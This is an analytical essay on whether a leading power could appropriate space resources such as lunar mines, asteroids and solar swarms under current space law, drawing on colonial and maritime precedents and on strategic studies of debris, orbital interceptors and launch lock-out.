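A lunar mine is the easiest case. The operator needs permission from its own government, keeps ownership of its machines and gets no title to the land. Ownership of the ore is disputed, but several governments have already decided in the miner's favour. The treaty sets no limit on the mine's size or duration. The 1980 factory would process 4,500 tonnes of soil a year, which is hard to describe as taking the Moon. After 20 annual doublings, it would process nearly 5 billion tonnes a year, and the comparison with a fishing boat would be less convincing.

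The American reading is harder to apply to an asteroid that a company consumes entirely. Owning each load might be lawful once it has been removed, but eventually there would be no celestial body left for other states to access freely. An asteroid 50 metres across weighs about 130,000 tonnes. If all the material were usable, a 100-tonne seed factory that doubled its mass every year would turn the whole asteroid into machinery in a little over ten years.

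The company could reply that there are millions of other asteroids, so nobody has lost much, or that a rock this small isn't a "celestial body", since the treaty never defines the term. Freeland and Ahmed's draft includes a possible duty to avoid "the destruction of a celestial body", but this too is in the part on which there is no common understanding. For an ordinary small asteroid, the company probably has the better argument. Its argument would be much weaker for a rare kind of asteroid that others also wanted, and a leader that dismantled Mercury would have a weaker one still.

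The law is least developed for the solar swarm, which matters most to the leader's share of the total. Every satellite already uses sunlight, and nobody thinks it needs title to the light. A phrase in the July 2025 draft would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources, but it is in brackets, which means that states haven't agreed on it. Russia wants a broader concept that includes orbits, energy and radiation. *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group* likewise calls for "the broadest possible interpretation".

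A swarm that dimmed Earth would clearly break the rules on due regard and harmful interference. But Earth intercepts so little of the Sun's output that the leader could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and take nearly everything else. Opponents would have to argue that collecting most of the Sun's light is appropriation "by means of use or occupation". That is a good argument, but there is no threshold for how much of the light someone can collect before it counts as appropriation. A swarm that took only a thousandth would already supply far more energy than any economy on Earth uses, and its owner could truthfully say that 99.9% was still available to everyone.

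Due regard might even help the first arrival. If a latecomer planned to shade the first arrival's working collectors from a closer orbit, the latecomer would be the one interfering and would have to consult before starting.

### Who could enforce the rules?

No court can hear a complaint about a mine or a swarm unless both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia don't accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. All three can veto action by the UN Security Council.

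The Liability Convention of 1972 covers damage from space objects. Canada used it after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978. It asked for 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. If the two sides in a claim can't agree, the convention's claims commission can only make a recommendation, unless both have agreed to be bound by its decision. The convention covers injury and property damage, but not the lost chance to mine an asteroid that someone else has used up.

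The remaining constraints are the leader's own government, which licenses its companies, and pressure from other states. Other states could refuse to recognize the leader's title or to buy its products, but this would have little effect on an industry that turned nearly all its output into more equipment in space. Withholding chips or lithography machines would do more harm, as long as the industry still had to import them.

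The General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, an option GCSP raises for the duty of due regard. The Assembly doesn't need the great powers' consent to ask. The opinion wouldn't bind anyone, but it could settle what counts as a breach, which governments would need to know before acting together.

### Proposals for new rules

Most proposals in Vienna deal with ordinary mining. The Netherlands wants further work on priority rights, a comprehensive register and a procedure for settling disputes. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) describes a possible "grand bargain" in which new rules would support private companies while protecting essential public policies. Freeland and Ahmed's list of topics for future negotiation also includes an international licensing system and a duty to share some of what a country extracts.

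Sharing could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what a country has to share. A leader that had to share only the metals it brought home would give away very little, because most of its output would stay in space. If it instead had to hand over a tenth of all its new equipment, and the recipients used it to build more at the same rate, the leader's share of all equipment would fall by about 7% each time the total doubled. After ten doublings its share would have halved, for example from 90% to 45%. No state in the April debate proposed anything so drastic, and the American delegate called it counterproductive even to discuss sharing resources that nobody had yet extracted on a large scale.

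*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses space law in the context of an industrial explosion. It suggests restrictions on taking resources in space, which could be an outright ban on owning or using them, a requirement to get UN approval first, or a widely endorsed norm. The restrictions might limit how many objects a country puts into orbit, or apply only farther from Earth. They could be temporary or conditional, for instance taking effect only after the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

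A conditional rule is easier to accept because it requires states to give up nothing today, but the condition is hard to choose. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already about half a percent of world output, but that figure includes a lot of satellite navigation and television equipment on the ground. A better trigger might be the mass of machinery that a country has built from material in space, which is currently zero. An industry that starts at 1% of the size of Earth's economy needs 6.6 doublings to match it, which takes less than seven months if it doubles every month. The Vienna group will have spent five years on non-binding principles, so states would have to negotiate the whole agreement, including the penalties, before the condition was met.

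### Would a dominant power obey?

One objection is that a country strong enough to take most of the solar system could ignore a treaty, or leave it with a year's notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They think rivals could agree to share power and resources while none of them knows who will win, but that the winner would have no incentive to share afterwards.

Suppose a fifth of all resources is worth half as much to a country as having everything, because the first fifth meets its most important needs. The country should then prefer an agreement that guarantees it a fifth, worth 0.5, to a one-in-five chance of winning everything, worth 0.2. But once it has won, it would rather break the agreement, because keeping everything is worth 1 and honoring the agreement is worth only 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could make such agreements credible, for example if both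 sides could verify that their automated armed forces would keep to a treaty. Nobody has shown that this would work, and a leader might refuse the inspections it would require.

Their other reply is that law can matter before the leader is dominant. If an exclusive grab clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. A rule can help even if the leader does not intend to obey it, because governments unsure whether others will act need a shared idea of when to act. The leader's allies, suppliers and engineers might also be less willing to help with something plainly illegal. At present, a leader could go from collecting samples to running a mine, then to declaring a safety zone and taking control of a whole asteroid, with a respectable legal argument at every step and no obvious point at which its rivals should resist.

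Some evidence suggests that governments care about staying within the rules. Congress denied any claim to sovereignty in the same law that allowed Americans to own what they mine, and Duffy's written warning was about a keep-out zone, not a sovereignty claim. But nobody has had much to gain from breaking the treaty so far, so restraint over a few kilograms of lunar soil is weak evidence of how a country would behave if it could capture most of the Sun's energy.

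Early norms could also favour the leader. The most successful recent effort to set them is the Artemis Accords, in which 63 countries agree that extraction can be lawful. If the leader is the United States, many of the countries whose objections or export controls might have slowed it down have already signed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Rules that diplomats write for small lunar mines could therefore still be in force when someone starts to build a swarm. States worried about this have a practical reason to oppose the bracketed phrase on solar energy now, while no one has much to lose by deleting it.

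## Past races for unclaimed resources: did the strongest economy take the most?

Countries have had the chance to take enormously valuable resources on land, at sea and in the orbits around Earth, but not yet farther out in space. In the largest of these races, for colonies, countries' gains did not match their shares of the world economy, and the strongest economy did not take nearly everything.

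### Colonial land

Portugal started first, taking Ceuta in North Africa in 1415, and Spain soon followed. In 1494 the two countries divided the lands outside Europe between them along a line through the Atlantic. The English, French and Dutch ignored the line, and neither Portugal nor Spain was strong enough to enforce it. By 1815 Britain was the dominant imperial power and its rivals had lost much of what they once held, according to *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas* (O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, 1998). Europe and its possessions covered 55% of the world's land then, and 84% by 1914.

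People lived in almost all of this land and had their own governments, though the claimants saw it as unclaimed. A wartime article in Utah Digital Newspapers lists what each European power held in Africa in August 1914, "with native ownership ignored everywhere".

The table compares each country's land, including colonies, with the output of the home country alone. The output shares come from estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Most of the land figures come from Otto Hübner's statistical tables, which Lenin reprinted in a 1916 work on imperialism. Lenin's work is partisan, but the areas are ordinary reference data. The Belgian figure adds the newspaper's 909,000 square miles to the area of Belgium itself.

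| Country | Land in 1914, million km² | Share of world land | Share of world output, 1913 | Land share ÷ output share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33.8 | 25.2% | 8.2% | 3.1 |
| France | 11.1 | 8.3% | 5.3% | 1.6 |
| Belgium | 2.4 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.5 |
| United States | 9.7 | 7.2% | 18.9% | 0.4 |
| Germany | 3.4 | 2.5% | 8.7% | 0.3 |

The last column varies tenfold. It would be close to 1 in every row if countries had taken territory in proportion to the size of their economies. Belgium's colony was almost as large as all of Germany's colonies combined, although Germany's economy was seven times as large as Belgium's.

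These totals are the result of several centuries of conquest, so the last rush for colonies is a better test. By the economist J. A. Hobson's count, five European countries took about 10 million square miles between 1884 and 1900. Only Britain's share was roughly in proportion to its economy, with 37% of the land and 35% of the five countries' combined output in 1913. France got 36% of the land with 22% of the output, Belgium 9% with 5%, and Portugal 8% with 1%. Germany got 10% of the land with 37% of the output.

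The United States had the largest economy, but it was still settling its own continent, and its overseas colonies covered only 0.3 million square kilometres. Britain had the strongest navy and a network of ports from earlier centuries, and in 1880 its colonies covered about 20 million square kilometres. Germany, which became a single country only in 1871, still had no colonies in 1880.

The small countries did well mostly because the large ones distrusted each other. King Leopold II of Belgium privately owned the Congo until it became a Belgian colony in 1908. He promised free trade there, and each great power preferred a weak neutral owner to a strong rival. Portugal had British protection. Lenin thought small states kept their colonies mainly because the big powers couldn't agree on how to divide them, and these two cases fit that explanation. A small space power might benefit in the same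 way if the United States and China each wanted to keep the other out of a particular place.

### What the Berlin Conference changed

Fourteen states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to discuss trade on the Congo and Niger rivers and rules for claiming African territory. They consulted no Africans. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* describes the principle of effective occupation as the conference's most important result. To claim land, a power now had to set up an authority there that could protect existing rights and trade; raising a flag was no longer enough. On this account, the rule drove the colonizers inland.

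Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) give the conference much less credit in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, finding that it drew borders only for the Congo and left the rules on occupation vague. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* adds that the occupation rule covered only the African coast, so powers often claimed land in the interior without occupying it.

The race sped up afterwards. Paine and colleagues calculate that Europeans had claimed 22% of the land more than 300 kilometres from the coast by 1887, 58% by 1895 and 90% by 1902. A strict occupation rule should have slowed them down, because occupying land is expensive. In practice, though, the powers agreed that whoever signed a recognized treaty with an African ruler gained that ruler's whole territory. This made claims cheap, and every power feared being left out. The low cost of claims probably mattered more than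 the vague occupation rule.

### Did the land pay?

Winning land did not bring a matching share of world output. Britain's colonial territory grew by about half between 1876 and 1914. But Goedele De Keersmaeker estimates from Maddison's data that the whole empire's share of world output, including India's, fell from 24% in 1870 to 20% in 1913. Germany's share rose from 6.5% to 8.7% in that time. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura conclude that in a world of free trade, empires were at best irrelevant to Europe's long-run growth. Even Britain, which gained the most from its empire, had far more important economic links outside it.

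A supporter of industrializing space could answer that nineteenth-century growth depended on factories and skilled workers, and that land would matter more once machines could do all the work. The United States is the best historical evidence for this view. Its share of world output rose from under 2% in 1820 to 19% in 1913, while settlers took a continent from its Native American inhabitants and built farms, mines and railways across it. Immigration and European investment also contributed a great deal to this growth. Still, this is the closest precedent for a small economy becoming the largest by expanding into new territory. It is less encouraging for whoever pays for the first expedition, because the colonies Britain had founded broke away in 1776, before most of the growth.

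### The sea and the seabed

Countries divided the waters near their coasts without a race. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has exclusive rights to the fish, oil and minerals within 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) of its shore, an area called its exclusive economic zone. These rights don't depend on who fished there first or who has the most ships. A small inhabited island in the open ocean gives its owner about 430,000 square kilometres of sea (π × 370²), which is more than the land area of Germany. Kiribati, a Pacific country with about 130,000 people, has a zone roughly as large as India.

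Earlier colonization still affected how much ocean each country got. France has one of the two largest exclusive economic zones in the world, almost all of it around islands and territories left over from its empire. Germany's zone is less than 1% as large.

The system grew out of claims that countries made on their own. The United States claimed the resources of its continental shelf in 1945, and Chile and Peru claimed waters out to 200 miles in 1947. Other governments copied them instead of resisting, since every country with a coast could gain. The first country to claim resources in space couldn't count on the same response, because most countries would have nothing equivalent to claim.

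Beyond these zones, the convention makes seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts them under the International Seabed Authority. When a company from a rich country applies for a site, it normally has to offer an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority can reserve half of it for developing countries. The Authority has issued exploration contracts but has not finished its rules for mining.

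The United States never joined. It licenses its companies under its own 1980 law instead, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency responsible, merged the reviews for exploration and mining into one. S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) says the change could let the United States start the industry unilaterally.

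One of The Metals Company's areas covers about 122,000 square kilometres and holds an estimated billion tonnes of metal-rich nodules (*The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*). NOAA certified the exploration application for this area. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September because the agency had not published the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

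The Authority has not stopped the world's largest economy from acting alone, but this has not yet produced a mine. An American permit also protects its holder mainly against other Americans. A Chinese company with a contract from the Authority for the same patch of seabed would have no reason to respect the American permit. But in its own waters, the United States can sell exclusive access, and it does so cheaply. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports a bid of $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or 19 cents an acre.

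The two strongest powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, had claimed no part of Antarctica when a treaty froze all claims and banned new ones in 1959. Seven other countries had. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) treats Antarctica, the high seas and the seabed as possible models for the Moon, and recommends that the UN working group clarify which parts of those models would fit. The Antarctic freeze has held for more than 60 years, but it has never been seriously tested because nobody has found anything there that would be profitable to mine.

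### Orbits and radio frequencies

In 1976 eight countries on the equator tried to apply the coastal principle to space by claiming the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays over one point on the ground, which makes the orbit valuable for broadcasting. The countries that owned satellites never accepted the claim.

Priority for satellite frequencies goes mostly to whoever files first. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps a register of these frequencies. A government submits an operator's plan, and the filing date determines its priority. Later users of the same frequencies have to coordinate with the earlier filer if they could cause interference. If satellites in the geostationary ring need to be two degrees apart to share a frequency, only 180 can fit. Tonga, one of the world's smallest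 economies, filed for 16 places in the late 1980s and settled for six after other users protested.

Filing is still cheap, and filings now cover many more satellites. In 2023 SpaceX applied through Tonga for 29,998 satellites, according to PolicyTracker. New Space Economy describes two later Chinese filings for 96,714 satellites each, neither of which commits anyone to build them.

To discourage hoarding, ITU (2019) introduced deadlines for large constellations in some frequency bands. An operator has seven years from its filing to get a first satellite working. After that, it has two more years to launch 10% of the constellation, five to launch half and seven to launch all of it. The holder of one of the Chinese filings could therefore wait nine years before it needed 10% of its satellites, or 9,671, in orbit, which is far too slow to restrain an industry that doubled every year.

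The register covers frequencies and doesn't assign altitudes. Altitude is scarce in low orbit because satellites cross each other's paths at up to 15 kilometres per second. Ten times as many satellites at one altitude means about a hundred times as many close approaches, because the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of satellites. A single operator can time its own satellites to miss each other, but a newcomer at the same altitude would need that operator's cooperation and would probably go elsewhere. Debris from a collision can make an altitude dangerous for everyone for years. There is no agreed figure for how many satellites low orbits can hold, since it depends on how well operators steer and share data.

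SpaceX has come closest to a winner-takes-all result. It operates most of the world's working satellites, although its revenue is tiny next to the output of any large country. Its lead comes mainly from cheap launches, which let it put up satellites faster than rivals who could file just as early. To keep that lead, it must constantly replace its satellites, because those in low orbit last only about five years. Priority in the ITU's register would matter less to Starmind than to Starlink if Starmind's data centres communicated mostly by laser, because the ITU doesn't allocate light.

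### The sunlit peaks of the Moon

The scarcest known sites in space are the almost permanently sunlit areas near the lunar poles, which total about one square kilometre. The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5 degrees, so the Sun circles close to the horizon there all year. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) describes these areas as mostly thin strips along ridges and crater rims. One map of the south pole shows four peaks that are sunlit more than 80% of the time, and the best-lit patches there cover only a few hundred square metres each. The dark craters that may hold ice cover thousands of square kilometres, so power would be harder for a polar base to secure than water.

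The solar telescope that could keep others off a peak would need very little equipment. Elvis and colleagues describe a small rover that unspools 100 metres of bare wire and hangs it on posts along the ridge. The wire would pick up radio waves longer than 10 metres and could distinguish directions to within about six degrees. The telescope would have real scientific value, because an unbroken record of the Sun is easier to analyse. Electrical equipment nearby would spoil the signal, and a visiting rover might knock over the posts, so the treaty right to visit would be of little use. The owner could then trade its position for concessions elsewhere.

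It is less certain that other states would accept this. Elvis and colleagues point out that in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling was not for scientific purposes, so governments can sometimes agree that research is a pretext. They suggest time-limited licences for the peaks, perhaps with compensation for countries that can't use them.

The peaks are also less scarce than the ground area suggests. Ten metres above the surface, a 200 by 500 metre region near the south pole is sunlit more than 90% of the time. Taller masts would reach this much sunlight in more places.

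A fast-growing lunar industry would soon need more power than a peak could supply. A wall of solar panels 10 metres high along a 500-metre ridge would produce about 1.4 megawatts at 20% efficiency, slightly less than NASA's 1980 factory needed. Each ridge could therefore power roughly one seed factory, and the leader would have to move to ordinary ground after the first few doublings. In Metzger's model, a rival confined to ordinary sites from the start would fall about 16-fold behind over five generations. If only the first two generations fit on the peaks, the gap would be about threefold. A threefold lead would still be valuable and might decide who gets started at all, but it wouldn't give the leader a permanent monopoly on lunar industry.

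### Which of these conditions hold in space

A first arrival does best when there are few good sites, when it can keep others out cheaply, and when the rules reward arrival.

| Resource | Few good sites? | Cheap to keep others out? | Do the rules reward arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| African land, 1880s | No | Between Europeans, by treaty | Yes |
| Coastal waters | Fixed by coastlines | Usually | No |
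| International seabed | Some rich areas | No | Under American law, but not the Authority's |
| Geostationary orbit | Yes | Yes, by filing | Yes, though less than at first |
| Low orbits | Increasingly | Partly | For frequencies |
| Sunlit lunar peaks | Yes | Yes, with fragile equipment | In practice |
| Asteroids | Few are easy to reach | Only one at a time | Disputed |
| Sunlight | No | Not until a swarm is nearly complete | No rule yet |

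All three conditions hold at the peaks and in the geostationary orbit, which together could supply only a minute fraction of the solar system's energy. The conditions are weakest for sunlight, which makes up nearly all of that energy. Collectors can go almost anywhere around the Sun, so a leader couldn't shut others out by occupying a few good spots. Asteroids are in between. There are millions of them, but Elvis and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how many are accessible. They also caution supporters of first-user rights on the Moon that the country that gets the peaks may not be the one that later reaches the asteroids' much larger resources. A precedent that helped it on the Moon could then exclude it from those resources.

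The scarce sites could still matter if they led to the abundant ones. European trading posts on the African coast covered little land but influenced where later colonies began. A good launch altitude or a lunar ridge might do the same for an industry that went on to build a swarm.

The historical comparison is weakest on speed. Between 1870 and 1913, Britain's economy grew fast enough to double in about 37 years. Europeans claimed most of the African interior in 15 years, too short a time for growth to change the balance between them much, so diplomacy, navies and existing footholds determined who got what. An industry in space that doubled every year would double 15 times in the same period, so a lead of a few years could matter more than any of these. The colonial race is a reasonable guide to how countries behave when claims are easy to make and rivals are close, but we can learn very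 little from it about equipment that can copy itself. The nearest equivalent at the time was a settler population, and even a fast-growing one took more than 20 years to double.

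## Strategic analysis: could rivals be shut out, or stop the leader?

A leader that can't outgrow its rivals might try to keep them out of space. Every newcomer to space has to start with a rocket from Earth, so a country that could stop everyone else's rockets would have the solar system to itself. But its rivals could use force too, and a young space industry would be easy to cripple.

### Could debris close off space?

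A leader might send out the equipment it needed, then deliberately spread debris so that nobody could follow. Fin Moorhouse studied this method in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). When satellites collide, they break into fragments, which can hit other satellites and make more fragments. Engineers call a runaway version of this Kessler syndrome.

Moorhouse treats low orbit as a shell evenly filled with fragments. For a rocket passing through it,

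expected collisions = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of impact and T is the time the rocket spends in the shell. If every hit is fatal, the chance of getting through is e^(−expected collisions). A rocket needs only about eight minutes to cross the shell, whereas a satellite stays there for years. At present about one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision.

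The table uses Moorhouse's pessimistic estimates. The last two columns give the number of launches needed for a 50% chance that at least one gets through.

| Debris in low orbit | Expected collisions per launch | Launches needed, no shielding | Launches needed if shields stop 99% of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | 1 | 1 |
| After a severe accidental cascade | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate, lower estimate | 10 | 15,000 | 1 |
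| Deliberate, higher estimate | 100 | about 10⁴³ | 2 |

Even a severe accident would therefore raise the cost of reaching space by only about 28%, not counting lost cargo. Deliberate debris could in theory close off space completely, but shielding is very effective against it. The number of launches needed rises exponentially with the amount of debris, while the protection needed rises only in proportion to the debris. Moorhouse calculates that layered shields like those on the International Space Station might add about 10 tonnes to a Falcon 9, and relatively less to a bigger rocket. He is less sure how they would perform against the worst kinds of debris.

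Deliberately blocking access to space with debris would take thousands to tens of thousands of tonnes of it on worst-case assumptions, and Moorhouse thinks the true figure could be 10 to 1,000 times higher. Nobody could launch that much quickly or in secret. Debris also spreads around the planet, so the leader couldn't leave a gap for its own rockets, and the debris would destroy its satellites along with everyone else's. The leader would therefore need a space industry that no longer depended on Earth. Moorhouse doubts that a leader strong enough to defeat the coalition that would surely form against it would need the debris.

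In the discussion of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, he explained that he had expected deliberate debris to matter a great deal, but came to think it mattered much less after studying it. He didn't study sabotage of launch sites or attacks on rockets in flight, and he warns that these could be far more effective.

### What a lock-out would cost

The follow-up, *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, October 2026), estimates the costs of two strategies (Stone posts as JordanStone). In a "soft lock-out", the leader takes the best orbits and lunar sites and leaves latecomers with worse ones. This would add an estimated $49–73 billion, or about 5–7%, to the cost of a $1 trillion presence in space. A rival paying 7% more would be a tenth of a doubling behind, which is a delay of five weeks if industry doubles every year.

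In a "hard lock-out", the leader would stop rivals by force, using interceptors in orbit to destroy their rockets during launch. Stone and colleagues estimate that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, assuming that each set of interceptors lasts five years and four sets are needed. The United States could afford the resulting $30–80 billion a year. Stone and colleagues know of no earlier cost estimate for a lock-out, although Everett Dolman's *Astropolitik* argued in 2002 that control of Earth orbit would bring dominance on the ground.

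Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses the same possibility. If Starship gave the United States nearly all of the world's launch capacity, and it also had interceptors in orbit, it might be able to "pull up the ladder" and stop rivals from following it into space. Interceptors in low orbit circle the planet, so most are out of reach of any given launch site at any moment, and a great many are needed to keep a few within reach. Only a country with very cheap launch could put up that many and keep replacing them.

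Rivals could respond in several ways. Parrack and Davidson consider jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Stone and colleagues add anti-satellite weapons, threats of war on Earth, and launching more rockets in a short time than the interceptors can stop. Their cost estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, so it would rise if rivals built more.

How many of a rival's rockets the leader would have to stop depends on closure, the share of its own machinery that the rival's lunar factory can make. If the factory could make all its own parts, the leader would have to stop nearly every rocket, because a single 100-tonne seed factory that got through could grow without further imports. If the factory had to import 5% of its machinery, stopping nine cargoes in ten would cut its long-run growth by nine tenths. Lock-out would therefore work best against import-dependent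 industry, which countries are likely to build first but which brings the leader the smallest reward.

It would also have to last. An industry that began at $1 trillion would need almost nine doublings to match the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world, even if that capital stopped growing. At one doubling a year, the leader would have to shoot down other countries' rockets, or credibly threaten to, for nine years. With a five-year doubling time, it would have to do so for 43 years.

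Stone and colleagues put the chance that lock-out leads to a decisive strategic advantage at about 5%. They give 10% to a baseline case in which space merely reflects the balance of power on Earth, and 85% to a case in which growth in space gives the first mover a big lead that a well-funded rival could still close. The 5% seems reasonable, but the 85% looks high because it requires both an industry that can multiply in space, which nobody has demonstrated, and rivals who start noticeably later.

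### Golden Dome today

The United States is already trying to build interceptors of this general kind for missile defence. Golden Dome, a programme President Trump launched in January 2025, is supposed to include satellites that ram missiles while their engines are still burning. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls them the programme's most contentious element. The country currently relies on 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles.

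Golden Dome's progress so far has mostly been in contracts and ground tests. Congress had set aside about $25 billion, but in February 2026 Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the think tank CSIS, said that "vanishingly little" of it was under contract (transcript in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, 2026). By August the programme had committed 90% of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). That month Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, reported that SpaceX and Northrop Grumman had carried out successful ground tests. The programme's first large-scale tests mainly checked software and command systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

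Golden Dome's orbital part could require thousands of interceptors. This constellation doesn't exist yet, as Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, and it may never be built. Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the whole idea in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. In *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, Waterman (2026) lists a price of around $1 trillion, partisan disputes and the president's personal branding as threats to the program's survival.

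A system that failed as a missile shield could still block a rival's space launches. A missile shield has to stop many missiles at once, and a single failure could destroy a city. A blockade would face far fewer targets, since China launched fewer than two space rockets a week in 2025, from a few well-known sites. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the limited aims of stopping small attacks and strikes meant to kill the country's leaders. Those limits are therefore less reassuring to a rival space power than they might seem.

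China tried to shoot down a missile in October 2026 with a weapon fired from its satellite Shiyan-33, according to a Reuters report described in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026). Reuters' anonymous sources didn't know whether it worked, and the Pentagon has confirmed only that it knew of a test. A month before the test, the US Air Force secretary announced that the United States has weapons in orbit, without saying what kind or how many. If both countries end up with interceptors, each might be able to stop the other's launches, and neither could expect to expand into space alone.

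### The danger to nuclear deterrence

An interceptor that can hit a rocket can also hit a nuclear missile, so a rival can't separate the threat to its space programme from the threat to its deterrent. This is dangerous because an imperfect missile shield is far more useful to whoever strikes first. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and an enemy's surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The remaining 30 are enough to deter the attack. But if the enemy also has a shield that stops 90% of the missiles fired at it, only three get through, and the enemy might be tempted to attack. Without the surprise attack, 30 of the 300 would get through the same shield.

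The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that countries about to lose their deterrent have a reason to escalate sooner, especially in a crisis. Russia and China have called Golden Dome destabilizing, a claim that CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025) addresses. Melissa Dalton, a former Pentagon official, is more hopeful. In the February discussion at CSIS, she said the programme could lead to talks with Russia about its nuclear and space weapons, and to ways of managing crises with China.

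Both views could be right at different times. A government can bargain away a shield while it is still mostly a budget item, but once the shield is a year from completion, rivals have only that year to act before it is finished. Nuclear powers have weapons that an orbital shield would miss, including cruise missiles that never leave the atmosphere. The shield alone probably wouldn't end deterrence, though a government might not want to rely on that.

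Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to lock others out but not use it. This is plausible, because destroying another country's rocket over its own territory would be an act of war, and a nuclear power might respond to it as one. American allies would also want to keep launching. But one president's restraint doesn't bind the next, and a rival planning ten years ahead would have to consider what a less cautious president could do with the system. The capability could also affect negotiations even if it were never used.

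### Could space make up for a Chinese lead on Earth?

Parrack and Davidson also ask whether an American lead in space could make up for a Chinese lead on Earth during an industrial explosion. Suppose China has 200 units of industry on Earth, while the United States has 100 on Earth and one in space. If everything doubles every year, the United States stays at about half of China's level for as long as Earth has room for growth.

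Suppose growth on Earth stops after five years. China has 6,400 units, while America has 3,200 on Earth and 32 in space. America's space industry would need another 6.6 years to close the gap. In the meantime, China could put 1% of its economy into space and have 64 units there, twice as many as America. A lead in space makes up for having less industry on Earth only if China can't follow, either because America blocks its rockets or because China hasn't learned to build enough of them. A country with twice the industry should be able to build enough rockets fairly quickly once it has a good design.

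Space could help the weaker economy sooner militarily, because only a few thousand tonnes of satellites can provide substantial surveillance, communications and missile defence. That might protect a country while it was behind, but it wouldn't make its economy catch up.

Parrack and Davidson list four advantages of being first to industrialize space: scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, space robotics, and mass that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Scarce orbits seem to be worth only a few percent of the cost of a large project, based on the estimate for soft lock-out. Iteration is worth more, because lunar trials are slow and an early starter can publish its successes without revealing what broke. Better robots would add to this advantage by repairing equipment that would otherwise be wasted.

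The advantage in mass is the only one of the four that grows with the industry. If the leader's factories make 10,000 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, a rival would have to launch about 40,000 tonnes into low orbit to match them from Earth. That would cost only $4 billion at $100 per kilogram, but it would take China more than a century at its 2025 launch rate. With its own equivalent of Starship flying once a week, China could do it in about five years. It could also send a seed factory instead of matching the leader tonne for tonne, and would then be behind only by the number of doublings it had missed.

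### Hidden growth

Stone suggests that a first mover could disguise the early stages of a Dyson swarm as ordinary asteroid mining by claiming that its solar collectors powered the mine. The collectors would be so thin that telescopes on Earth could hardly see them edge-on, and the Sun would hide anything on the opposite side of Earth's orbit. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that someone could do this, and even then not for long.

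Even 20% may be too high for a swarm of any size. A working collector has to face the Sun, and one that is farther from the Sun than Earth is, as most asteroids are, can never do so while edge-on to Earth. A collector closer to the Sun can, but only briefly as it and Earth move around their orbits. All collectors also give off the heat they absorb. At one-third efficiency, collectors supplying as much energy as people use today would have to cover about 44,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Denmark. Another country could look behind the Sun with a space telescope elsewhere in the solar system. The project would also have to begin on Earth, with a huge research effort and a series of launches.

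Secrecy would help the first mover if it did work. Stone's figures imply that equipment would double every 7.6 months, so after a year of secrecy the first mover would have three times as much as a rival that learned of the program then and immediately started with the same amount the first mover had started with.

An owner could hide the purpose of the equipment more easily than the equipment itself. Everyone could see the mine and still believe that its owner meant to sell metal or fuel. The best way to tell would be to track the output, because an ordinary mine ships most of what it produces, while a growing swarm turns most of it into more machinery. Governments could ask operators for figures on how they use their output long before anyone had a swarm.

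### Putting a rival in the shade

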